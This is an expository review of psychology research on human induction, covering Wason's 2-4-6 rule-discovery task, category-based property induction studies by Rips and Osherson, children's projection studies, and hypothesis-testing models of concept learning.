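# Hypothesis testing and category-based induction in human reasoning

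## Two ways psychologists study induction

Induction is reasoning to a conclusion that the evidence supports but does not guarantee. A traveller who expects the morning train to be late because it was late all last week is reasoning inductively, and so is a doctor who diagnoses a patient from four symptoms. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1950s, mostly with two sorts of task. In rule discovery, people look for a hidden rule by proposing and testing hypotheses. In category-based induction, also called property induction, people learn that one or more categories have some property and judge whether another category has it too.

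### Two tasks to try

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known rule-discovery task. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told each participant that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. He added that the rule concerned a relation between the three numbers and not their absolute size, which excluded rules such as "all numbers below 50". Participants then wrote down three numbers of their own, with their reason for choosing them, and he told them whether those numbers fitted the rule. They could repeat this until the session ended, but he asked them to use as few sets of numbers as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

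The task is worth trying before reading on. Readers can write down a rule that 2, 4, 6 brings to mind, the next three numbers they would ask about, and their reason for choosing them.

The category task takes less time. Suppose that this is true:

Robins have sesamoid bones.

Psychologists can study category-based induction by asking people how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that sparrows have sesamoid bones. They then ask the same question about penguins and about all birds, and check whether the ratings change.

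### Induction and deduction

In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if all mammals have hearts and dogs are mammals, then dogs must have hearts. The inference from robins to sparrows is not deductively valid, because robins could have the bones and sparrows lack them.

Most psychologists now define induction broadly, as Kemp and Jern (2013) do in *A taxonomy of inductive problems*, counting an inference as inductive if its conclusion does not follow deductively from its premises. Both of the tasks above are inductive on this definition, since neither three numbers nor a fact about robins entails the answer. Another common definition, that induction goes from the specific to the general and deduction from the general to the specific, fails on examples that Heit (2007) gives in *What Is Induction and Why Study It?* "Dogs have hearts, therefore wolves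 have hearts" goes from one specific category to another, but it is not a valid deduction. "Dogs have hearts, therefore at least some mammals have hearts" starts from something specific, but it is valid once one grants that dogs are mammals.

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that nothing validates a method of induction the way logic validates a deduction. However many robins a person has examined, no deductive argument rules out that the next one will be different. Psychologists have mostly left this problem to philosophers and studied how people actually use induction. In *Properties of inductive reasoning*, a review of 25 years of experiments, Heit (2000) says that people reason inductively all the time and do so very systematically.

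### Arguments and their strength

Researchers who study category-based induction use terms from logic. A premise is a statement that the participant accepts as true, such as "robins have sesamoid bones." The conclusion is the statement that the participant judges. The premises and conclusion together form an argument. An argument can have several premises, as in "robins have sesamoid bones, ducks have sesamoid bones, therefore sparrows have sesamoid bones."

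Inductive arguments about categories can be general or specific. A general argument draws a conclusion about a category that includes the premise categories, as in reasoning from robins to all birds. A specific argument draws a conclusion about a category at the same level as the premise categories, as in reasoning from robins to sparrows.

*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Smith, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) defines argument strength as how far believing the premises leads a person to believe the conclusion. This is easy to confuse with the simpler notion of how firmly the person believes the conclusion. Heit illustrates the difference with the argument "lemons have seeds, therefore all mammals have hearts." Everyone accepts the conclusion, but not because of the premise about lemons.

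The same distinction appears in two ways of putting a number on strength. One can take the probability of the conclusion given the premise, written P(conclusion | premise). Or one can take the change that the premise brings about:

P(conclusion | premise) − P(conclusion)

For the lemon argument, the first number is close to 1 and the second is 0. The second is closer to the definition, but participants who see the premise and rate how likely the conclusion is give something more like the first.

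This is one reason experimenters like blank properties, which are properties that participants have almost no beliefs about, such as having sesamoid bones. If the property were flight instead, "Robins fly, therefore sparrows fly" would get a very high rating and "Robins fly, therefore penguins fly" a very low one, and both ratings would reflect only what people already know about sparrows and penguins. With a blank property, they have no such answer to recall. Any remaining difference between the ratings for sparrows and penguins should then come from the categories and how people think robins are related to each.

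No property is completely blank. The word "bones" rules out worms and suggests an anatomical trait that most members of a species would share. Well before these experiments, the philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued that only some properties are fit to extend to new cases. Outside the laboratory, people usually know much more about the properties they reason with. Experimenters use blank properties to hold that knowledge constant while they study other factors.

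### Hypotheses and tests

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) has the clearest vocabulary for describing rule discovery. The domain is all possible cases, which in Wason's task means every possible set of three numbers. The target set is the cases that fit the rule the learner is trying to discover. A hypothesis is the learner's candidate for the rule, and it also picks out a set, the cases that would fit if the hypothesis were right.

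The learner has succeeded when these two sets coincide. A hypothesis can go wrong by including cases outside the target set or by leaving out cases that belong to it. Two hypotheses are the same if they cover the same cases, even if they are worded differently. For example, the same sequences of three numbers fit both "three consecutive even numbers, going up" and "start from an even number and add two, twice".

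Suppose the learner's hypothesis is "three consecutive even numbers". Asking about 6, 8, 10 is a positive test, because the hypothesis predicts that these numbers will fit the rule. Asking about 2, 4, 7 is a negative test, because the hypothesis predicts that they will not.

"Positive" here describes the answer the learner expects, not the one the experimenter gives. The hypothesis is wrong if the experimenter answers no to 6, 8, 10 (a positive test) or yes to 2, 4, 7 (a negative test). The opposite answers agree with the hypothesis but don't prove it, since a different rule could have produced them.

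The scheme also applies outside number puzzles. Klayman and Ha imagine an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about which stars have planets. The target set is the stars that do have them. Pointing the telescope at a star that should have planets under the hypothesis is a positive test, and pointing it at one that should not is a negative test. The number puzzle makes three simplifications that an astronomer cannot rely on. The experimenter's answers are never mistaken, exactly one rule is correct, and a rule that is nearly right counts as wrong.

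### Where the two traditions come from

The rule-discovery tradition goes back to *A study of thinking* (1956), by the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin. Their subject was categorising, which they describe as treating things that we can tell apart as equivalent. They point out that people can distinguish roughly seven million colours but get along with about a dozen common colour names. They also held that people invent categories rather than simply finding them in nature. If so, it makes sense to ask how a person arrives at one category when so many others were available.

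One of their experiments, which Wason describes, used 81 cards. The cards showed every combination of four attributes: the shape of the figures (cross, square or circle), their colour (green, red or black), their number (one, two or three) and the number of borders (one, two or three). The experimenter had a concept in mind, such as "red circles", and the participant pointed to one card after another to find out which were examples of it.

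Suppose the concept is some combination of values joined by "and". Each of the four attributes is then either fixed at one of its three values or left open, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. Excluding the one that leaves everything open, and so admits every card, there are 255 possible concepts. Now the participant learns that a card with three red circles and two borders is an example. The concept must then fix at least one of that card's four values and leave any others open, which can be done in 15 ways. Next the participant tries the same card with one border instead of two. If it is also an example, borders do not matter and 7 concepts are left; otherwise they do matter and 8 are left. A well-chosen card therefore cuts the possibilities roughly in half whatever the answer, and much of the interest of the experiment lay in whether people choose such cards.

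Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), two of Wason's former doctoral students, describe how the number task grew out of this work in their obituary, *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*. Bruner and his colleagues had noticed in passing that participants often ran redundant checks that could only confirm what they already thought. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that scientific hypotheses differ from others in that evidence could show them to be false. Wason wanted to know whether people try to falsify their own hypotheses, and to test this with a task more like science than a table of cards.

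He therefore replaced the earlier set of 81 possible cases with an endless supply. Participants had to make up each case themselves, with no display to remind them of alternatives, and so had to decide how much evidence was enough. They kept a written record because he did not want to test their memory. Most announced at least one wrong rule, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how to interpret this.

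Work on categories and their properties began separately. In *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, Rips (1975) told participants that every member of one species, such as horses, had an unknown disease, and asked them to estimate what proportion of each of several other species had it. According to Heit, the setting was a small island and the disease was new and contagious. Rips wanted to see how the structure of a category such as mammals affects a simple inductive judgement, and found that the estimates depended on which species had the disease to begin with.

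Later researchers kept the basic design and varied nearly everything else. In the main variants Heit lists, premises may be sentences or pictures, presented one at a time or several together, and may concern a whole category or a single animal. Participants may rate one argument on a scale or choose the stronger of two. With infants, an experimenter can watch what the child tries to do with a new toy. Researchers have usually made the convenient assumption that all of these tasks draw on the same underlying process. Animals remain the favourite material because people have rich categories for living things, and psychologists have documented those categories well.

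Kemp and Jern point out that "feature induction" and "categorical induction" are two names for the same problem, while "feature learning" refers to a different one.

### What the tasks share and where they differ

In both tasks the evidence is sparse and fits many conclusions. The numbers 2, 4, 6 are consecutive even numbers, but they also add up to twelve, and the first two add up to the third. Sesamoid bones might belong to robins alone, to small birds, to all birds or to everything with a backbone, and the premise about robins is equally consistent with each. Both traditions set out to explain why people still choose one conclusion, often quickly and with some confidence, when logic alone cannot settle the choice.

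The two tasks differ mainly in who chooses the evidence. In Wason's task, the learner chooses it, and a learner who chooses badly may never see the case that would have shown their hypothesis to be wrong. In Rips's task, the experimenter supplies the evidence and the participant only judges what follows from it. Wason's design is therefore good for studying how people search for evidence, and Rips's for studying what they infer from it.

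The two traditions also differ in whether an answer can be checked. Wason knew the rule, so he could mark an answer right or wrong, but nobody can mark an estimate of how many rabbits on an imaginary island have an imaginary disease. Researchers who ask for such estimates look instead for patterns across many judgements, and they need some further standard to call a pattern an error.

The division between choosing and receiving evidence is not strict. Bruner and colleagues covered both, with one chapter on "selection strategies", for people who choose their own cards, and another on "reception strategies", for people who must take the cards as they come. Outside the laboratory, the two activities overlap. A biologist who has found an odd bone in a robin has to decide what to believe about sparrows for now and which bird to examine next.

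### Four accounts

Psychologists have offered four main accounts of how people manage this.

- People induce a rule by proposing a hypothesis, testing it against cases, and revising or replacing it when it fails.
- People generalise by similarity, extending a property from one category to another to the degree that the two are alike.
- People weigh many hypotheses at once, giving each a probability and shifting those probabilities as evidence comes in.
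- People reason from what they know about the property itself, such as what causes it or how it spreads, so that a disease and a bone may travel from robins to quite different animals.

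## Regularities in how people extend a property between categories

### Similarity and typicality

For *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, Rips ran three experiments with 404 undergraduates to learn which relations between two species lead people to extend a disease from one to the other on an imaginary island. To measure these relations, he first had one group of students rate how similar various animals were to each other and to their category as a whole. He then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns such ratings into a map on which similar animals lie close together. The map of birds includes a point for the word "bird" itself, and the closer a bird lies to that point, the more typical it is. Bluejays, for example, lie closer to it than geese do.

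A second group made the estimates about the disease. Rips tried to predict their estimates from the distances on the map between the two species, between the premise species and the category, and between the conclusion species and the category.

Students gave higher estimates when the two species were more similar. Those who learned that rabbits had the disease, for example, gave higher estimates for dogs than for bears. Estimates were also higher when the premise species was more typical, even after accounting for similarity. A disease found in bluejays led to higher estimates for other birds than a disease found in geese. The typicality of the conclusion species made no difference. According to Heit, people were as willing to draw a conclusion about a goose as about a bluejay, other things being equal.

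Rips explained the typicality effect by proposing that when people know little about a property, they assume it is spread across species in the same way as properties they know better. A typical bird shares many of its known properties with other birds, so a new property of that bird probably belongs to other birds too. An atypical bird shares fewer, so other birds may not have its new property.

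The missing effect of conclusion typicality calls for some caution, because this method can easily hide one. If the premise is the most typical bird and sits right beside the word "bird" on the map, its distance to any other bird is almost the same as that bird's distance from the category. Similarity and conclusion typicality are then nearly equal, and no statistical analysis can separate their effects. With premises of middling typicality, and conclusions matched for similarity to the premise, people rate arguments with typical conclusions as slightly stronger, though Heit knew of no report of this effect when he reviewed the field in 2000.

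### Eleven pairs of arguments

Osherson and colleagues added many more regularities to the ones Rips had found. They described thirteen, eleven of which take the form of a choice between two arguments. They gave 80 students such choices, asking them to pick the argument whose facts gave a better reason to believe its conclusion. Both arguments in a pair used the same blank property, such as using serotonin as a neurotransmitter. In the table, an arrow separates the premises from the conclusion, so "robins → all birds" means "robins have the property, therefore all birds have it".

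| Regularity | Argument expected to be stronger | Argument expected to be weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins, bluejays → sparrows | robins, bluejays → geese |
| Premise typicality | robins → all birds | penguins → all birds |
| Conclusion specificity | bluejays, falcons → all birds | bluejays, falcons → all animals |
| Monotonicity (general) | sparrows, eagles, hawks → all birds | sparrows, eagles → all birds |
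| Monotonicity (specific) | pigs, wolves, foxes → gorillas | pigs, wolves → gorillas |
| Diversity (general) | hippos, hamsters → all mammals | hippos, rhinos → all mammals |
| Diversity (specific) | lions, giraffes → rabbits | lions, tigers → rabbits |
| Nonmonotonicity (general) | crows, peacocks → all birds | crows, peacocks, rabbits → all birds |
| Nonmonotonicity (specific) | flies → bees | flies, orangutans → bees |
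| Asymmetry | mice → bats | bats → mice |
| Inclusion fallacy | robins → all birds | robins → ostriches |

Some of these preferences were nearly unanimous. In the test of premise typicality, 73 of the 80 students chose the argument from robins over the one from penguins.

The diversity effect was less one-sided. For the conclusion about all mammals, 59 students found hippos and hamsters more convincing, while 21 preferred hippos and rhinos. The majority's choice is reasonable. Hippos and rhinos are both huge, thick-skinned plant-eaters, and may share a property for that reason. Hippos and hamsters have little in common beyond being mammals, so a property found in both is more likely to be found in mammals generally. But this one comparison cannot establish that diversity alone explains the result, because some of the 59 may have been responding to typicality if students also regard hamsters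 as more typical mammals than rhinos.

Monotonicity is the tendency for an added positive premise to strengthen an argument. For example, if sparrows and eagles have a property, adding that hawks have it too strengthens the conclusion that all birds do. But adding rabbits to crows and peacocks weakened an argument about all birds, with 68 students preferring the version without rabbits and 12 the version with them. The two results are compatible because hawks are birds and rabbits are not. Once rabbits have the property, it no longer seems peculiar to birds, so the reader starts to think about animals in general, of which three species are a small sample.

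The preference is odd, though, because the fact about rabbits does not count against any bird, and a property that belonged to every animal would belong to every bird too. Osherson and colleagues accounted for this and the other regularities with their similarity-coverage model, which uses only judgements of similarity.

Asymmetry was the weakest of the eleven regularities. Rips found that a typical premise strengthens an argument but a typical conclusion has no effect, so swapping the premise and conclusion should change the argument's strength. Mice are more typical mammals than bats, so the argument from mice to bats should be stronger than the reverse. But 41 students chose the argument from mice and 39 chose the argument from bats, about the split expected by chance.

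Osherson and colleagues then repeated the test with 60 students. They told the students that the facts always give somewhat more reason to believe one conclusion than the other, and asked them to pick an argument however small the difference seemed. They also presented the pair about mice and bats among other pairs. Forty students chose the argument from mice and 20 chose the argument from bats. If everyone had guessed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in seventy tries, so the preference is probably real, but it took some effort to elicit. One possible reason is that typical conclusions help an argument a little, which would cancel part of the advantage of a typical premise.

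### Why the inclusion fallacy is an error

Of the 80 students, 52 thought that robins having a property was a better reason to believe that all birds have it than to believe that ostriches have it. The other 28 chose the argument about ostriches.

The trouble with the majority's choice is that ostriches are birds. Whenever all birds have the property, ostriches have it as well. There are also cases in which ostriches have it and some other bird does not. So the conclusion about ostriches has to be at least as probable as the conclusion about all birds, whatever one has learned about robins:

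P(all birds | robins) ≤ P(ostriches | robins)

Anyone who gives a 60% chance that all birds have a property must give at least a 60% chance that ostriches have it. Heit suggests that people break this rule because they judge by similarity. A robin is much like their idea of a bird and very unlike an ostrich, so the inference from robins to all birds seems stronger than the inference from robins to ostriches. The mistake appears only with an atypical member such as the ostrich. People generally find narrower conclusions better supported, as they did when they preferred "all birds" to "all animals".

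The 52 students can perhaps be defended. The inequality concerns the probability of the conclusion once the premise is known. If argument strength means how much the premise changes that probability, the fact about robins can give more support to the conclusion about all birds. This would happen if, out of 100 equally likely properties, robins had 50, ostriches had 60, both had 30, and all birds had 20. Before learning that robins have the property, one should give all birds a 20% chance of having it and ostriches a 60% chance. Learning that robins have it leaves 50 candidates. All birds have 20 of those, so their chance rises to 40%. Ostriches have 30, so their chance stays at 60%. The conclusion about all birds is still less probable, but it is the only one the premise has made more probable. Since the students had to say which facts gave a better reason for belief, some of them may have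 judged the arguments by this change.

That defence does not cover everything people do. Heit also reviews experiments from 1998 by the psychologist Steven Sloman, in which participants rated "birds, therefore sparrows" as stronger than "animals, therefore sparrows". Both arguments are deductively valid, because every sparrow is both a bird and an animal. Since they also share a conclusion, they are equally strong on either measure, and preferring one is an error. Sloman could prevent this error by reminding people that all sparrows are animals. People evidently know such facts but often fail to use them unless reminded. The same lapse probably explains most of the 52 choices.

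### Uniform and variable categories

How strongly one example supports a generalization also depends on how much the members of the category vary. The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a great many instances hardly help. In 1983, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues tested one possible answer, that people rely on their beliefs about variability.

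Forty-six psychology students at the University of Michigan were asked to imagine exploring a little-known island. In the scenario, they found a blue bird called a shreeble that nested in a eucalyptus tree, an obese, brown-skinned man of the Barratos tribe, and a rare element called floridium that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. For each of these six properties, the students estimated what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos men or samples of floridium would share it. Some students read about one example of each kind and others about three or twenty. All the examples of a kind had the same properties.

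For both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos, the most common estimate was 100%, even after a single example. Students were much more cautious about obesity and about the colour of shreebles, a kind of bird. On average, they generalised further from one piece of floridium or one brown-skinned man than from twenty shreebles or twenty obese men. A larger sample clearly raised the estimates for obesity. It also seemed to raise those for shreebles, but that rise could have been due to chance. Estimates for floridium were already so high that they could hardly rise.

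The students also had to explain each estimate. Thirty-one of the 46 explained their estimate for the conductivity of floridium by saying that all samples of an element are alike. For obesity, only 5 gave a similar reason, and they estimated on average that 79% of Barratos men are obese. The 31 who mentioned that people differ gave an average estimate of 53%. This fits the idea that beliefs about variability drive the estimates. But the students gave their reasons after their numbers, so some may have looked for a reason that suited the number.

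In the study, participants treated the same tribe, the Barratos, as uniform in skin colour but variable in weight. This means people judge how much a certain kind of thing varies in a certain kind of property, and they have no basis for this judgement when the property is blank. Heit's summary of the study, that people generalise more readily to uniform categories, is a convenient shorthand that does not quite fit this result.

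### Children's projections from humans

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey extended the task to children in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985). She tested adults and children aged 4 to 10 in Boston. Each participant learned that one kind of creature (a person, a dog or a bee) had something unfamiliar inside it, such as an omentum. Some days later, Carey asked which other animals, plants and objects had one.

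Older children and adults extended the property from dogs to other animals, and more readily to mammals than to insects. Four-year-olds who learned that people have an omentum extended it widely, most of all to the animals most like people, but those who learned the same thing about dogs or bees hardly extended it at all. Four-year-olds were also much more willing to extend the property from people to dogs than from dogs to people. Medin and Waxman (2006), in *Interpreting Asymmetries of Projection in Children’s Inductive Reasoning*, point out that the youngest children were more likely to extend a property from people to bugs than from bees to bugs, which similarity alone cannot explain.

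Carey took these results as evidence that young children have no separate understanding of biology. She argued that they understand living things through what they know about human minds and behaviour, using people as the model, and only later come to see humans as one animal among many. If young children regard people as very typical animals, the result is a premise typicality effect much like the one Rips found in adults.

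Medin and Waxman point out that other explanations fit the asymmetry equally well. City children know far more about people than about other animals, and they may generalise more freely from what they know. In Tokyo, children who had raised goldfish generalised from both goldfish and people. Alternatively, being asked about people may remind children that people are not animals in the everyday sense of the word, which would make them less likely to infer that people have an omentum because dogs do. Medin and Waxman prefer this second explanation. As they would expect, the asymmetry is smaller among speakers of Indonesian, in which the word for animal cannot apply to humans.

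Several attempts to repeat Carey's study had used quicker procedures and failed to reproduce her results, even with city children. Medin, Waxman and colleagues (2010), in *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children’s Reasoning*, therefore followed her method closely with 381 children. The children lived in Chicago, in a rural and mostly European American part of Wisconsin, or on the neighbouring reservation of the Menominee, a Native American people. Each child learned about the omentum of either a person or a dog and, a day or two later, answered questions about 16 pictures.

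The 4- and 5-year-olds in Chicago behaved as Carey's had. They extended the property to other animals more readily from people than from dogs, and more readily from people to dogs than from dogs to people. In each of the two rural communities, children of that age showed only half of this pattern. The rural European American children generalised better from dogs than from people, but were still readier to go from people to dogs than the reverse. The Menominee children generalised better from people, but showed no such asymmetry between people and dogs. Humans come from the bear in the Menominee origin story, and 86% of the Menominee children extended a property from people to bears, against 67% of the children in Chicago and 52% of the rural European Americans.

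So Carey's finding holds for the kind of children she studied, but not all children pass through this stage in the same form. It is less clear why they differ. Rural children were far more likely than city children to have a dog, which seems to favour familiarity as the explanation, but Medin and colleagues found no reliable effect of owning a pet on how children generalised.

Familiarity may also explain some of the effect of typicality in adults. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, but most participants also see them more often. *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction*, a thesis, reports seven experiments on what makes a premise effective, several of which compare the effects of familiarity and closeness to the category average. In some of them, participants learned new categories so that the experimenter could control how often they met each member. The thesis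 concludes that people use a rule of thumb based on familiarity, which accounts for much of the effect usually credited to typicality. If so, typical premises would still make stronger arguments in most experiments, since typical members are usually familiar, but Rips's explanation for this would need revising.

### Heit's summary and the evidence from children

Most of these results come from students at American universities, who judged a small number of arguments chosen by the experimenters. Each count given above for Osherson and colleagues concerns one pair of arguments, so the 59 to 21 choice is much stronger evidence about hippos, hamsters and rhinos than about varied premises in general. The largest retest of the eleven regularities is by Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*. They gave 110 people choices from a pool of 792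 pairs and found effects of similarity, premise typicality and conclusion specificity throughout, but no reliable effect of diversity, asymmetry or the inclusion fallacy. Experts and people in other cultures also sometimes depart from the usual patterns.

Heit's own summary, drawn up in 2000, contains eight results that he thought any theory of induction should explain:

1. People extend a property more readily when the premise and conclusion categories are similar.
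2. They do so more readily when the premise category is typical. He lists no such finding for the conclusion category.
3. They do so more readily when the conclusion category is uniform. He lists no such finding for the premise category.
4. More premises make an argument stronger, though the evidence for this in children is weak.
5. More varied premises make an argument stronger. The evidence in children is mixed, and too much variety may not help even with adults.
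6. Adults and children draw different inferences about different properties.
7. People extend some properties widely and others, such as temporary or idiosyncratic ones, hardly at all.
8. Which categories count as similar depends on the property in question.

The reservations about children in items 4 and 5 rest on a handful of studies. In 1992 a team led by Alejandro López showed children pictures of animals with some hidden property. Nine-year-olds found five animals more convincing than three when the conclusion was about all animals, but not when it was about bears. Five-year-olds showed no preference in either case, even when the experimenter counted the animals for them. Nine-year-olds also preferred varied premises only for general conclusions, and five-year-olds did not prefer them.

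López and his colleagues thought that specific conclusions were harder because they require an extra step. To get from several animals to bears, a child first has to think of a category that includes them all, whereas a conclusion about animals already names that category. Carey had offered a different explanation for a similar result. She told 6-year-olds and adults that dogs and bees shared a property. The adults extended it to animals of all kinds, including birds and worms, but the children extended it only to other mammals and insects. Perhaps the children could reason from varied evidence but lacked a developed idea of "animal" to apply it to.

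Heit and Ulrike Hahn therefore tried more familiar material in 1999. They showed children three very different dolls that a girl called Jane played with and three Barbie dolls that a girl called Danielle played with, then asked which girl would like to play with a baby doll. On this and similar questions, children from 5 to 8 years old chose the answer that fitted the more varied set 74% of the time. Young children can evidently make some use of variety. But guessing which toys a girl likes differs in several ways from judging what is hidden inside an animal, and Heit left open which of these differences made the task easier.

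## The view that people induce rules by proposing and testing hypotheses

On this view, learners have a definite rule in mind, act on it until a case contradicts it, and then try another. If so, an observer should be able to work out the rule from a learner's choices. Performance should also improve in jumps, since a learner either has the right rule or does not. Psychologists found good evidence for both predictions in the 1960s, using cards and simple figures. Later models also use definite rules but allow much richer ones.

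### Two ways of searching 81 cards

In the 81-card task of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, a first example with three red circles and two borders leaves 15 possible concepts. Suppose the correct one is "red circles".

Bruner and colleagues described several strategies, including successive scanning and conservative focusing. Scanners test one concept at a time by choosing a card that should be an example if their guess is right. Focusers choose cards that each differ from the first example in only one attribute. The table shows, for one learner of each kind, how many concepts still fit all the answers so far.

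| Scanner's guess and card | Answer | Concepts left | Focuser's card | Answer | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Circles": one green circle, one border | No | 14 | Three red circles, one border | Yes | 7 |
| "Red figures": two red squares, one border | No | 13 | Two red circles, two borders | Yes | 3 |
| "Three red figures": three red crosses, one border | No | 11 | Three green circles, two borders | No | 2 |
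| "Red circles": one red circle, one border | Yes | 1 | Three red crosses, two borders | No | 1 |

The focuser learns from the first two answers that borders and number do not matter, and from the last two that colour and shape do. Four cards are always enough for the focuser, one for each attribute. The scanner also finishes in four, but partly by luck. If the concept had been "three red circles with two borders", a scanner who began with the broadest concepts could have needed 14 cards to rule out all the other concepts.

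Scanning also puts more strain on memory. The scanner can identify the rule from the last card only by remembering the first two answers, because on its own that card fits "circles" and "red figures" as well as "red circles". A focuser has to remember only the first example and which attributes have turned out to matter.

Focusing depends on the concept joining its values with "and". If the concept were "red or circular", changing the colour of the first card would leave a circle, and changing the shape would leave something red. The answer would be yes both times, so the focuser would conclude that neither colour nor shape matters. People seem to notice this. In *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, McGlynn gave such problems to groups working together and found that they focused less when the concept used "or".

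People who choose cards in these ways clearly have some plan. But when a learner asks about a green circle, an observer cannot be sure whether the learner has "circles" or some other rule in mind, and asking may change what the learner does next.

### Levine's blank trials

The psychologist Marvin Levine found a way around this in 1966. His participants saw two figures at a time and chose the one they thought was correct. Kenoyer (1970) describes the procedure in *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*. Each problem had 16 trials, and Levine said "right" or "wrong" only on the first, sixth, eleventh and sixteenth. He had decided in advance which he would say, whatever the participant chose. The four trials between one answer and the next were blank, meaning that he said nothing.

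Without feedback, participants have no reason to change their minds, so the blank trials should show which hypothesis they currently hold. A single choice would not be enough. Someone who picks a large black X on the left may be going by size, colour, letter or position. Levine therefore arranged the figures so that each hypothesis would lead to a different series of choices, as in this set of four pairs:

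| Blank trial | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large black X | small white T |
| 2 | large white T | small black X |
| 3 | small black T | large white X |
| 4 | small white X | large black T |

A participant who thinks the large figure is correct will choose left, left, right, right. One who thinks black is correct will choose left, right, left, right, and one who thinks X is correct will choose left, right, right, left. Each of the eight simple hypotheses (large, small, black, white, X, T, left and right) gives a different series. The other eight of the 16 possible series of four choices, such as left, left, left, right, fit none of the hypotheses, so a participant who chose at random would produce one of them about half the time.

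Halff (1971), in *The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals*, summarises Levine's results with figures that varied in eight attributes. About 91% of the series of choices fitted a single hypothesis, and in about 95% of cases that hypothesis also predicted the participant's choice on the next trial with feedback. Participants kept their hypothesis about 94% of the time after "right" and dropped it about 99% of the time after "wrong". Since half of all random series fit some hypothesis by accident, the 9% that fitted none could mean that participants were guessing in as many as 18% of the series. Even so, participants mostly behaved as they would if they were testing hypotheses.

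Halff obtained much the same results from 40 University of Michigan students, who each worked through 16 problems. Only 4% to 6% of their series fitted no hypothesis, depending on the group. When he told some students that they had been wrong, he also showed them the correct figure again, which raised the chance that their next hypothesis would be correct from about 21% to about 30%. Showing the figure after a correct choice made little difference, as one would expect if people rethink mainly when a hypothesis fails.

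Halff's instructions probably helped produce such orderly behaviour. He told the students that only one attribute mattered, and that any mixture of solutions would cause at least one error in a blank series. He also paid them eight cents for each series without errors. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow one hypothesis at a time very consistently, but not that they would do so without this encouragement.

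In 1968, Kenoyer and a colleague, Phillips, ran an experiment without blank trials. Participants had a list of eight possible rules. In one condition, the experimenters called the first three answers right whatever they were. They had chosen the figures so that every possible pattern of three answers fitted exactly one rule on the list, and that rule then became the correct one. Participants got 97.6% of the later answers right, whereas they would have got about half right if they had been guessing and had learned nothing from being told they were right. Kenoyer concludes that the participants learned something from the first three trials, but cautions that they may have worked out the rule afterwards from their own answers and not had it in mind from the start.

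### Learning in a single jump

In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, Tom Trabasso and Gordon Bower (1964) tested the prediction that performance improves in jumps. They asked 120 students to sort cards into four numbered categories. Each card showed a figure and a line and varied in five attributes, but only colour and shape mattered. Orange circles belonged in category 1, orange triangles in 2, blue circles in 3 and blue triangles in 4. Forty students had to discover the roles of both colour and shape. The other 80 learned the role of one of these at the outset and had to discover only the role of the other.

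On average, these 80 students improved gradually, from 56% correct on the first five cards to 96% on cards 46 to 50. But Trabasso and Bower found no improvement in the answers each student gave before his or her last error. Students were right about 55% of the time throughout this period, and averaged 4.31 errors in its first half and 4.23 in its second. Being right on one card also made them no more likely to be right on the next. Apparently each student did little better than chance until the right attribute came to mind, and then made no more mistakes. The average rose gradually because students made this jump at different times, not because each one slowly strengthened a habit.

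Trabasso and Bower turned this account into a simple model. In the model, a student who has not yet found the right attribute has the same small chance of finding it on every card, and until then is wrong half the time. The students with half the problem to solve made 10.6 errors on average, which implies a chance of 0.5 / 10.6, or about 4.7% per card. If the other 40 students were solving two such problems side by side, they should have made 18.56 errors on average, and they made 18.65. This is a demanding test because the model had to predict one group's errors from other people's performance on an easier task.

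Trabasso and Bower had also tried changing the correct answers halfway through, in experiments summarised in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (1966). They let students sort cards into two categories for five or ten trials. If a student then made an error, they swapped the categories without saying so. These students solved the problem with about as many errors as students whose categories stayed the same. If they had been gradually connecting red with one category and blue with the other, they should have made more errors, because they would have had to unlearn those connections. They therefore seem to have had no partial knowledge of the rule before they solved the problem. However, a further experiment with 220 students showed that students did remember something of earlier cards, so they were not starting completely afresh after each error.

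Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A fundamental property of all-or-none models*, looked for the same flat stretch before the last error in seven experiments, including studies of concept learning in children and maze learning in rats. The results largely supported learning in jumps, but some of the curves were not flat. The cards also made a jump more likely than it would be elsewhere, because the students had a complete list of attributes and knew how many of them mattered, so a single lucky guess could solve the problem. When Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, gave people a more complex task, whether they solved it had little to do with the number of errors they made or the content of the feedback. This is hard to explain if learners simply replace a rule whenever it fails.

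### Rules with exceptions

Most categories do not depend on a single attribute. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared rules of different complexity using eight figures, each large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. There are six basic ways to divide such figures into two groups of four. People found it easiest when one attribute determined the group, such as when all the black figures went together. The next easiest division depended on two attributes, with black squares and white triangles in one group and the remaining figures in the other. Three more divisions, in which one attribute determined the group for most figures but not all, were harder and about equally difficult. In the hardest division, every figure's group depended on all three attributes. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated part of the study in *Comparing models of rule-based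 classification learning* and found the same order.

If people learned groups by overall resemblance, we would expect a different order of difficulty. People quickly learn to group a large black square with a small white triangle when a two-attribute rule puts them together, even though the two have almost nothing in common. They are slower to learn a group made up of the large black square and the three figures that differ from it in only one attribute, although these figures look much more alike.

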